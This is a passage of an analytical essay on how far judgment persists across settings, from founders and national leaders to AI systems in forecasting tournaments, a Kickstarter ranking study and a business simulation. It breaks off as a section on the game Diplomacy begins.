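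Some of what looks like personal skill depends on a person's firm and colleagues. *Can They Take It With Them?* followed star security analysts, who research shares for investors, when they changed employer. On average, their performance dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or to weaker firms, while those who took teammates along or joined stronger firms showed no significant decline. Some decline is expected because people become stars partly through luck, but luck alone doesn't explain these differences.

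### Founders and their investors

People who found several companies provide a cleaner test, because they start with a new company each time. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies funded by venture capital. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. Other things equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again. The chance of success was 21% for first-time founders and 22% for those who had failed before, so experience alone added almost nothing.

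Part of the advantage came from timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time tended to do so again, which suggests their timing was not just luck. Founders who had outperformed others in the same industry and year also tended to do so again.

Gompers and colleagues suggest that reputation explains some of this. Good engineers want to join a founder who has already built a successful company, and customers worry less that the new firm will disappear. Founders with good timing outperformed their rivals in later ventures, but founders who had outperformed their rivals didn't later show better timing. That pattern is hard to explain if both come from one underlying talent, but it makes sense if well-timed success attracts better staff and customers.

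The study is also a weak test of whether skill transfers across domains, because about 61% of later ventures were in the same broad industry as the founder's first.

In the same data, first-time founders succeeded 20.9% of the time when backed by a highly experienced venture capital firm and 14.3% when backed by a less experienced one. For founders who had already succeeded, the investor's experience made almost no difference (32.2% versus 31.6%). Experienced firms may be better at spotting talent that nobody else has noticed, which would be a form of good judgment. They may also give more useful help or get the first look at promising companies.

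The gap between 30% and 22% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between success in one venture and success in the next. That sounds tiny beside the 0.65 between forecasters' scores in successive years, but a forecaster's yearly score covers dozens of questions and a venture is a single outcome. If r is the correlation between single outcomes, the reliability of a record of k outcomes is

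kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.1, a founder would need about 17 ventures for a record as reliable as one year of forecasting. Founders may therefore differ in lasting ability nearly as much as forecasters do, but hardly anyone starts enough companies to show it. (Reputation counts as ability in this calculation, so it is generous.)

Practice doesn't always improve a founder's foresight. *Entrepreneurial Learning and Strategic Foresight* (Peterson and Wu, 2021) examined 722 crowdfunded projects by 314 entrepreneurs, who had to predict when they would deliver their product. Their delays grew by nearly six weeks with each successive project.

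Peterson and Wu attribute this to entrepreneurs also learning how to make the next product better. Extra features affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee, and the entrepreneurs chose to deliver late rather than leave those problems unsolved. Their predictions got worse partly because they were attempting harder projects. Their worse predictions are evidence against the idea that experience fixes bad forecasts, but not much evidence that their decisions got worse, since delivering late may still have been the right choice.

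### Who gets a second post

All these studies can follow only people who were given another chance. In the example of the 1,000 leaders, suppose boards hire only from the 26 with perfect records. Every new hire then has the same record, so the records can't predict who will do well next, even though the 12 skilled leaders will do much better than the other 14. Past and future success can therefore be weakly linked among people who get top jobs, even if they are strongly linked among everyone who might have been hired.

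Selection affects founders in a similar way. Founders who failed appear in the data again only if they persuaded an investor to back them a second time. Those who did are probably better than the average founder who failed, so the true gap between past successes and past failures may be wider than eight points.

When executives change posts, reputation can make their judgment look better than it is. A famous name may attract better staff and cheaper loans, and the executive may get credit for decisions that subordinates made. The results in the second post will then look like a repeat of success in the first, even if the executive's choices were ordinary.

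### National leaders and commanders

Heads of government almost never run a second country, so researchers can't compare their results from one post to the next. It is hard even to show that leaders affect the economy, because the economy also affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

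Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth shifted more than usual after these deaths, which suggests that leaders affect it. The effects seemed strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. The estimates imply that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which over ten years would leave an economy about 16% larger than under an average leader.

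Jones and Olken's finding about growth is good evidence that it matters who leads a country, but it doesn't show that some leaders have better judgment in general. Growth may change because the successor wants something different, such as a larger army or a bigger share of the oil money for relatives. A leader may also suit one country at a particular time but do badly in other circumstances. Jones and Olken also found signs that leaders affect policy, particularly monetary policy, but that doesn't show whether leaders who are good for growth also handle wars or epidemics well.

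It is also hard to identify good leaders from economic growth during their terms. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 to economic growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. If annual growth varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the leader, chance would typically move the average over a four-year term by about 2.5 points, which is more than the typical difference between leaders. Even after ten years, chance would account for about half of the variation in leaders' records.

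Commanders fight battles more often than presidents face crises, so their records look more useful for measuring judgment. But a general who wins eight battles out of ten with twice the enemy's troops may be little better than average. If an average general would win 75% of battles with that advantage, the expected number of wins is 7.5, only half a battle fewer. A fair comparison would have to account for troop numbers, weapons, supplies, terrain and the skill of the opposing general.

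Adjusting for resources can also hide strategic skill. Good strategists try to avoid battles they would probably lose, and to bring more troops to the ones they fight. Adjusting for the number of troops at each battle removes the benefit of these choices from the comparison. Without the adjustment, though, generals can look skilled because their governments could afford bigger armies. Separating skill from resources requires knowing what each commander had available before the campaign and what else they could have done with it. Defeat also ends careers early, so long records come mostly from generals who won their first battles, through skill or luck.

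## AI systems in live forecasting tournaments

An AI system can answer hundreds of forecasting questions in a few months, and people can answer the same ones. A general's record, by contrast, may cover a dozen battles, each fought with different resources. In a live tournament, nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, which prevents leakage, where a model's training data or search results contain the answer or hints of it.

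By late 2026, it was very hard to tell from these tournaments whether the best AI systems or the best human forecasters were better. One group may still be better, because a tournament with too few questions can miss a real difference. Showing that AI is better would require a lead too large to be explained by luck.

### How a forecasting system works

A forecasting system is a language model together with the search tools, prompts and aggregation steps that its developers build around it. Suppose someone asks whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia, one of Harford's examples. A typical system first splits this into smaller questions, such as whether the law allows a wartime election and how the ceasefire talks are going. It turns these into search queries, collects articles and documents, and discards any that are old or irrelevant.

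Next the system looks for a base rate, such as how often governments at war have held national elections. Several models, or several runs of one model, then read the material and each give a probability, which the system combines into one forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the startup Cassi's system works roughly like this and has another model analyze the reasoning before it produces the final number.

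Much simpler systems also do fairly well. Metaculus runs dozens of bots that do a web search and then answer a prompt of about 30 lines, which its *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Each bot does this five times and combines the answers.

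Machines probably have their biggest advantage in search. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an agent from the forecasting company Preseen that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs, and monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel. De Neufville works with Preseen, but also reports that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability.

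Combining forecasts helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts removes only 18% of the variance in the error, and averaging a thousand removes 20%. If the correlation is 0.4, averaging ten removes 54%. So it can be worth adding a weaker model that makes different mistakes. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included xAI's Grok for this reason.

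These figures are based on the assumption that all the forecasts are equally good. In the spring tournament, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but teams of 30 or more did worse because they included too many weak bots.

Some developers also correct the probabilities their systems produce. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. If events that a system gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time, its developers can have it report 80% instead.

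Comparing Metaculus's own bots also gives some idea of which parts of a bot matter. Eight models were run at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better with higher effort. If effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, but they weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. The choice of search provider made no clear difference. The software around the model seems to matter more than it used to, since the best of the simple bots placed 2nd of 96 in mid-2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

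### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which the institute generates from regularly updated series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and are usually about one-off events.

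The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on July 21, 2024. AI systems have answered other questions since then, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains the adjustment from the benchmark's published code. For a market question, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.022, on different, later questions. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well AI models do on them.

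Before publishing a score, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions and converts the result to its Brier Index, where higher is better. That average changes as new questions resolve. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts didn't change. Scores can therefore be compared only with others from the same day.

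In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. If each system were as accurate as the superforecasters, the probability of it falling at least as far behind as it did by luck alone would be 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

None of these p-values is low enough to show that the superforecasters are better, but they don't show equality either, because we would often see a p-value of 0.14 if the superforecasters were slightly better. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

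Harford gives overall scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI system. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. Specialized systems had therefore closed nearly all of the gap between an untuned model and the superforecasters.

AI systems have done best on dataset questions, where they matched superforecasters in May 2026. By July, a preliminary leaderboard showed 17 entries above the superforecasters on these questions. The institute thought many of those systems probably were better at dataset questions, but noted that looking up data and working out base rates suits language models particularly well. Cassi also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Its lead of 0.005 in adjusted score is tiny compared with the 95% interval for the superforecasters' score alone,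 which runs from −0.035 to −0.002.

### Objections to the comparison

The human forecasts are more than two years old, and the institute warns that its extrapolation from them gets less reliable with time. The adjustment assumes, for instance, that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. The comparison therefore understates the AI systems' relative skill if market prices have become more accurate since then, and overstates it if they have become less accurate.

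It also assumes that a good forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus checked this and found that forecasters in general do better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market. But correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters faced only changed their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the assumption has little effect here.

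Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the July result, saying that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its clients get forecasts from people who discuss the question and keep revising their answers. The objection is serious because the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiments found that teams beat individuals.

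A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that ForecastBench was unfair to AI because it compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd. The complaint is fair, since the median of many independent superforecasters is probably more accurate than a typical one of them. But that median is probably also less accurate than a good team of superforecasters, so ForecastBench can't show that AI has matched such a team.

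Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. Its examples of supposed market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can look up the answers in a database afterwards, and past data helps a lot in predicting them. These questions are very different from how a government will respond to sanctions.

Another complaint, from a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that if developers keep entering systems, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. The survey, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat the benchmark's human score. The median superforecaster said by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI systems tied the human score five months later but haven't clearly beaten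 it.

New human forecasts would settle much of this. The institute planned another round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had apparently not reported results by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19 that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance." For ForecastBench, however, he still relied on the July post, which is much stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them.

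### Why copying a price can look like skill

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 97 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens means roughly a 97% chance. A system that knows nothing about the subject can submit 97%, and if the market is well calibrated, its expected Brier score is 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25. About half the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so a system that only copies prices can score very well on many of them.

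The institute ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus calculates that the models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the models' apparent skill came from the price, and their adjustments made it slightly less accurate.

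An earlier post by the institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment cites this as a sign that leading systems may be aggregating market prices "with extra steps." With a correlation that high, the forecasts can have differed very little from the market's. That doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasters working independently would both give low probabilities to very unlikely events. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

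A fairer measure of skill is how much a forecaster improves on the market price. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were both significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. If the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market had no advantage over it, about two would still look this good by luck.

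Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark always included, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute had named Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so its 0.004 probably makes it look better than it is.

Dominus also says the result shows that nobody beat the price they were shown, which is a little too harsh. The test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843 (lower is better), so a system that copied the price it saw would have lost to the market by nearly 0.008. About a quarter of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did better than copying the older price would have, though some of those may have been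 lucky or looked up a newer price.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems add information to market forecasts. Flahavan reports that Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the consensus in heavily traded prediction markets, but that averaging its forecasts with the market's improved on the market alone, which couldn't happen if the system only copied the market.

It is legitimate for an AI system to copy market prices, and a minister who wants the best forecast should want an adviser who checks them. But most of a government's questions have no prediction market, and a system's score with prices in the prompt is weak evidence of how well it will forecast those questions.

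### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus's contests avoid several of these problems. Each season, a team of professional forecasters answers the same new questions as the bots. Metaculus picks the professionals for their track records and clear explanations. The spring 2026 season had 99 of these shared questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

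The ten professionals had three days for each question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, but they made their own in the last hour and a half of those three days, so they may have benefited slightly from later news. Metaculus chose the team's ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so it didn't just pick the ones that had been lucky against the professionals.

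Each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, or the average for numeric questions. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. A score of zero is a tie. The table combines figures from Metaculus with the summer results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

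| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Who was ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Professionals |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | Unclear |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Professionals |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Professionals |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | Unclear |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | Unclear |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, which implies the interval in the last row. A gap of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the measured difference was about 0.3%, but the true difference could have been 6% or 7% in either direction, as with 64% against 60%. Narrowing that range would take many more questions.

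The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. The change between spring and summer was small enough that it would often happen by chance (p = 0.784), so it isn't evidence of further progress. The professionals have won all six contests, but only three of those wins, all before 2026, were statistically significant. In July 2026 Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led "by a large margin," which is no longer true.

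In spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions but led only slightly on average, because many of the bots' wins were bigger. The average is a better measure than the share of questions won because it takes the size of wins and losses into account. A team can win most questions just by being bolder. For example, if events have a 90% chance of happening, a team that says 97% beats a team that says 90% nine times out of ten, but loses heavily the other time.

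Individual professionals look stronger than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer, when professionals took six of the top ten places. But the professionals had an advantage because they could see what the others thought, while each bot worked alone. With hundreds of bots in the field, luck also strongly affects who comes first.

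Pooling forecasts still matters a lot for bots. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten's −0.26. A government that bought one forecasting system would probably get less accurate advice than the team results suggest, and averaging every system on the market would give even worse advice.

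### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament with about 50 questions a season, in which amateurs, professionals and bots compete individually. Bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In summer 2025 ManticAI, a system from a British startup, came eighth. The news article *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025) reported that it had beaten several professionals.

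In the Spring 2026 Cup, humans finished first and second, and Preseen's AI finished third. Astral Codex Ten called this a statistical dead heat, since luck plays a large part in any forecasting contest. One of Metaculus's simple bots did worse than most of the serious competitors, ranking 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 33rd among all 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%, but many of them answered only a few questions.

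AI did better in the Summer 2026 Cup. On August 20 a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of two humans with 621 and 588. Cassi and ManticAI were fourth and fifth, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Later questions could have changed these provisional standings. The Fall Cup has no final result yet, and Metaculus (2026) lists it as running until January 1, 2027.

The Cups suggest that AI can compete with very good amateurs, but they are weaker evidence that it has overtaken the best forecasters. De Neufville, whose partner company did well, compares the Cups to exhibition matches.

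### Finance, politics and other subjects

The published analysis of the spring Metaculus contest doesn't show whether AI is equally reliable on interest rates and on coups, which a government would want to know. The contest covered subjects from elections to cryptocurrencies, but the analysis compares the teams by question format, not by subject. The bot team did better than the professionals on numeric questions (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). There were only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises readers not to give these differences much weight.

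Many forecasters in the February survey thought AI was strong on weather, sports and financial data, and weak on geopolitics, where data is sparse and depends on context. AI's results on ForecastBench fit this view, since it has done best on the dataset questions, which are mostly of the first kind. Estimating how often a share price rises in a month takes a long data series and patience, which even a superforecaster may run short of after dozens of similar questions. So AI's apparent lead on these questions probably reflects thoroughness as much as judgment.

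Finance can also be hard for AI. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024 and found that it did about as well as the market. Its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they held their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's had dipped below 90%.

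This was correct, but a 92% forecast adds only 0.0064 to a Brier score if the event happens, whereas a 100% forecast adds 1 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always rounds 92% up to 100% will look better than the market for a long time. It would take many more rate decisions to tell whether the superforecasters knew something the market didn't or were only bolder.

Recent evidence suggests that good human forecasters can beat a market on politics. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming the Democrat won the uncalled race in Alaska. Iowa alone, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%, accounts for about 40% of the difference. The comparison doesn't include an AI system, so it can't show that people predict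 elections better than AI.

Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting the progress of AI itself. Alexander writes that earlier in summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September, so an AI lab that had consulted both would have got the same wrong answer from each. Systems that start from base rates and are told to favor the status quo will tend to make the same mistake as superforecasters when change is unusually fast.

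### What speed and cost add at equal accuracy

Even if an AI system is only as accurate as a panel of superforecasters, a government may have good reason to prefer it for its speed and low price. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of a skilled person's research in half an hour, and the forecast Alexander bought for $8 took five minutes.

ForecastBench's two market prices show roughly how much accuracy is lost through delay. The price that was ten days older had a Brier score 0.0076 higher, or about 10% worse. This is more than the 0.005 gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions. A slightly more accurate panel that needed ten days to report could therefore easily lose more accuracy through the delay than it gained. By the earlier calculation, in which the average loss is half the Brier score, a difference of 0.0076 is worth about $38,000 on a $10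 million decision. The loss would be smaller for slow-moving subjects and larger during a crisis.

Because AI forecasts are cheap, a ministry can also ask far more questions. It could have a system update 500 forecasts every night and alert officials only when one changes sharply, which no human team could do at a reasonable price. An official could also ask how the chance of an invasion would change under each of a dozen conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and Alexander points out that an AI system could make a forecast for each at a somewhat higher cost.

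Asking more questions helps only if the answers remain accurate. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute is now studying these questions with a replayable strategy game. For now, a ministry has better reason to trust an AI forecast of whether an invasion will happen than one of how sanctions would change the odds.

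## AI systems in business contests, strategy games and crisis simulations

Forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions rather than decisions. Several recent studies have given AI systems tasks more like strategy, such as picking promising ventures, running a company, bargaining with rivals and managing a nuclear crisis. Only some of these tasks have a score that everyone would accept, and not all of the studies include human participants.

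### The Kickstarter tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* is the paper behind NYU Stern's claim that AI may already surpass human judgment. Between October 31 and November 2, 2025, AI models and people predicted which of 30 live technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, which rules out leakage from that data.

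Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the campaign pages, leaving out names, backers' comments and the money raised so far. Each of 19 models compared all 435 possible pairs of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time. In each of these 870 comparisons, the model wrote a short analysis and picked a winner. The number of wins determined each project's place in the model's ranking.

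A group of 346 managers recruited online judged the same 870 comparisons, with each manager judging three pairs. Three investors with MBA training instead ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without using any technology.

The main measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. The last row of the table shows a simple rule that wasn't in the study. It puts the 13 physical products ahead of the 17 apps, websites and software projects, and orders each group at random. Its scores are averages calculated from the paper's list of projects.

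| Ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured by its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Physical products first | 0.54 | 69% | 42% |

Several other models scored above 0.60, and the average for all 19 was 0.51.

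Thirty projects is a small sample, even though they form many pairs. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.87 for Gemini and from about 0.10 to 0.70 for the best investor. The gap between them had a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the investor was the best of only three, so luck probably inflated Gemini's result more. The gap between Gemini and the pooled managers is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.001).

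The money column depends on even fewer projects. A keyboard-control ring and a modular vacuum cleaner together raised $911,000, 78% of the total for the five projects that raised the most. Anyone who picked both in their top five captured at least 78%, and anyone who left out either captured at most 66%. The managers, whose ranking was poor overall, beat all three investors on this measure because they picked both.

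The researchers repeated the exercise with 26 new projects and no human participants. Correlations were somewhat lower. The models' accuracy rankings in the two samples correlated at 0.54, so the differences between models aren't just luck. But a buyer couldn't safely pick the best model from one contest.

### How strong the human opponents were

The human range of 0.04 to 0.45 covers only four rankings, because three comparisons are too few to rank 30 projects. The managers' 0.19 comes from a combined ranking in which one or two people decided each comparison. The managers earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and a few of the most accurate could win a bonus of up to $100. The investors were current students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital. None of the human groups was chosen for a record of accurate predictions, and the paper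 acknowledges that nobody knows who the world's best strategic evaluator is.

The simple rule in the table makes the human scores look weak. It uses only each project's category, yet its correlation was higher than the best investor's. The comparison is a little unfair, because it's easy to find a good rule once the results are known. But someone who knew crowdfunding well might have started from a similar base rate, and the models may have done so too, since they were prompted to act as expert crowdfunding analysts. Gemini's 0.74 suggests that it also drew useful information from the projects' other details.

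So the tournament is decent evidence that good models beat ordinary managers at this task, and weaker evidence that they beat investors. It provides very little evidence of how they compare with the best humans.

The task is also a limited test of strategy. Every campaign had been collecting money for at least two weeks when the predictions were made, so the models were partly inferring results that were already on Kickstarter but that they weren't allowed to see. And ranking ventures is a level 1 question on the ladder in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, so it doesn't test advice to a founder on whether to cut the price, delay the launch or build something else.

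### Combining the rankings of people and models

The paper also averaged the rankings of people and models. Gemini and the best investor together scored 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but that small gain could easily be luck. The top three models combined scored about 0.69, and neither they nor larger groups did better than Gemini alone.

The paper warns of an "augmentation trap", in which a human check makes a good machine's judgments worse. This can happen when one side is much better than the other. If two rankings have independent errors and one is far noisier, giving them equal weight produces a less accurate ranking than using the better one alone.

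But nobody knew on November 2 that Gemini would come first. An investor picking one of the 19 models at random could have expected about 0.51. By comparison, 0.69 from a group of three would have looked good, although that group was also picked afterwards. A fairer test would be to choose the model by its record on earlier projects and then check whether adding a person helps on new ones. The study combined finished rankings, so it doesn't show what happens when people and models discuss a project before deciding.

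### Why agreeing with investors isn't accuracy

Earlier studies mostly compared AI ratings of business ideas with human ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) worked with a startup accelerator and a startup competition. They concluded that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. GPT-3.5's ratings of competition entries correlated at 0.52 with the expert judges' ratings. Judges also preferred business plans that GPT-3.5 had edited, by 0.14 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an edited plan would beat a random unedited one about 54% of the time.

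*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes a study by Doshi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 wrote 60 startup business models and several language models judged them two at a time. A follow-up used 60 real plans from an American university competition. Single AI judgments were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings pooled across models, roles and prompts came close to those of human experts.

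It doesn't show that either panel is right. Suppose the investors' ratings correlate at *a* with later success and the AI's ratings correlate at *r* with the investors'. The AI's own correlation with success can then be anywhere between

ra − √((1 − r²)(1 − a²)) and ra + √((1 − r²)(1 − a²)).

With *r* at 0.52 and *a* at 0.3, that range runs from −0.66 to 0.97, so the AI could be much better than the investors or worse than chance. For example, investors and models might both rate fluent pitches highly, though fluency may have little to do with whether customers buy.

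In the Kickstarter data, the best models' rankings correlated with the three investors' rankings at only about 0.2 to 0.58, partly because the models were more accurate. Scoring the models by their agreement with the investors would have penalized them for that accuracy.

### Running a simulated company

A simulation can score a whole series of decisions. Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a teaching exercise in which the player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one about 20%. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget between the two technologies. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old product. The new one needs several years of steady investment before it sells well, but a player who shifts to it too early runs out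 of money. A player who misses sales forecasts badly, or loses money three years in a row, is fired.

Many models were trained on material about this exercise. When the researchers asked six models how to win it, four gave detailed, consistent descriptions that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, products and customers and rewrote the briefing. None of the six produced anything useful when asked about the exercise under its new name. The researchers then ran 34 models through the exercise and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

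The score was an equal mix of total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, each scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. Scores rose from GPT-3.5 up to the small reasoning models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, and several other models also beat the average student. The trend then reversed, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other stronger models scored below the student average, although they did better on tests of science and conversation.

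They had made good profits but had underinvested in the new technology. In one run, GPT-5 recommended pausing all research on it because of the long lead times. They were also fired sooner, but the pattern was similar in an easier version where nobody could be fired.

How bad this is depends on what the owner wants, and the exercise doesn't specify whether players should pursue profit or growth. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on revenue and 0.1 on the new technology, while another scores 0.6 on all three. The second has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.43, but an owner who plans to take the profits and close the firm would prefer the first. Among the models, the two revenue measures correlated at 0.76, so the score came close to counting growth twice.

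When the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 and its peers improved slightly but still scored below what the smaller models had achieved under the original instructions. The smaller models focused on it too heavily and went bankrupt. Misunderstanding the goal therefore explains only part of the weakness. The results suggest that anyone asking an AI advisor for a plan should state the time horizon and try more than one wording.

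The comparison with students could be biased in either direction. The students were taking a course about disruptive technology, so they had good reason to expect the new product to matter. They also played at home with no grade at stake, and some may have used AI despite being told not to. Beating their average is a fairly low bar in any case. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the reversal may not hold for later ones.

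The simulation also teaches only one underlying lesson and has no rival that responds to the player. Prices fall on schedule whatever the player does. A company that invests heavily in a new battery would normally provoke a response from competitors, but a player who ignored that possibility would lose nothing here.

Another study in the same journal issue tested a skill from level 3 of the ladder, applying lessons from one setting in another. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam had people and eight language models match business problems with useful analogies. People often missed valid analogies but rarely misapplied one, while the models rarely missed valid analogies but often offered false ones that sounded coherent. A minister with a good sense of history could use such a list, but one without it might accept a false analogy, such as one between a fishing dispute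 and Munich in 1938.

### Games with negotiation and deception

Unlike Back Bay Battery, the board game Diplomacy has thinking rivals. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises. Players need allies to keep winning, though most winners eventually betray one.

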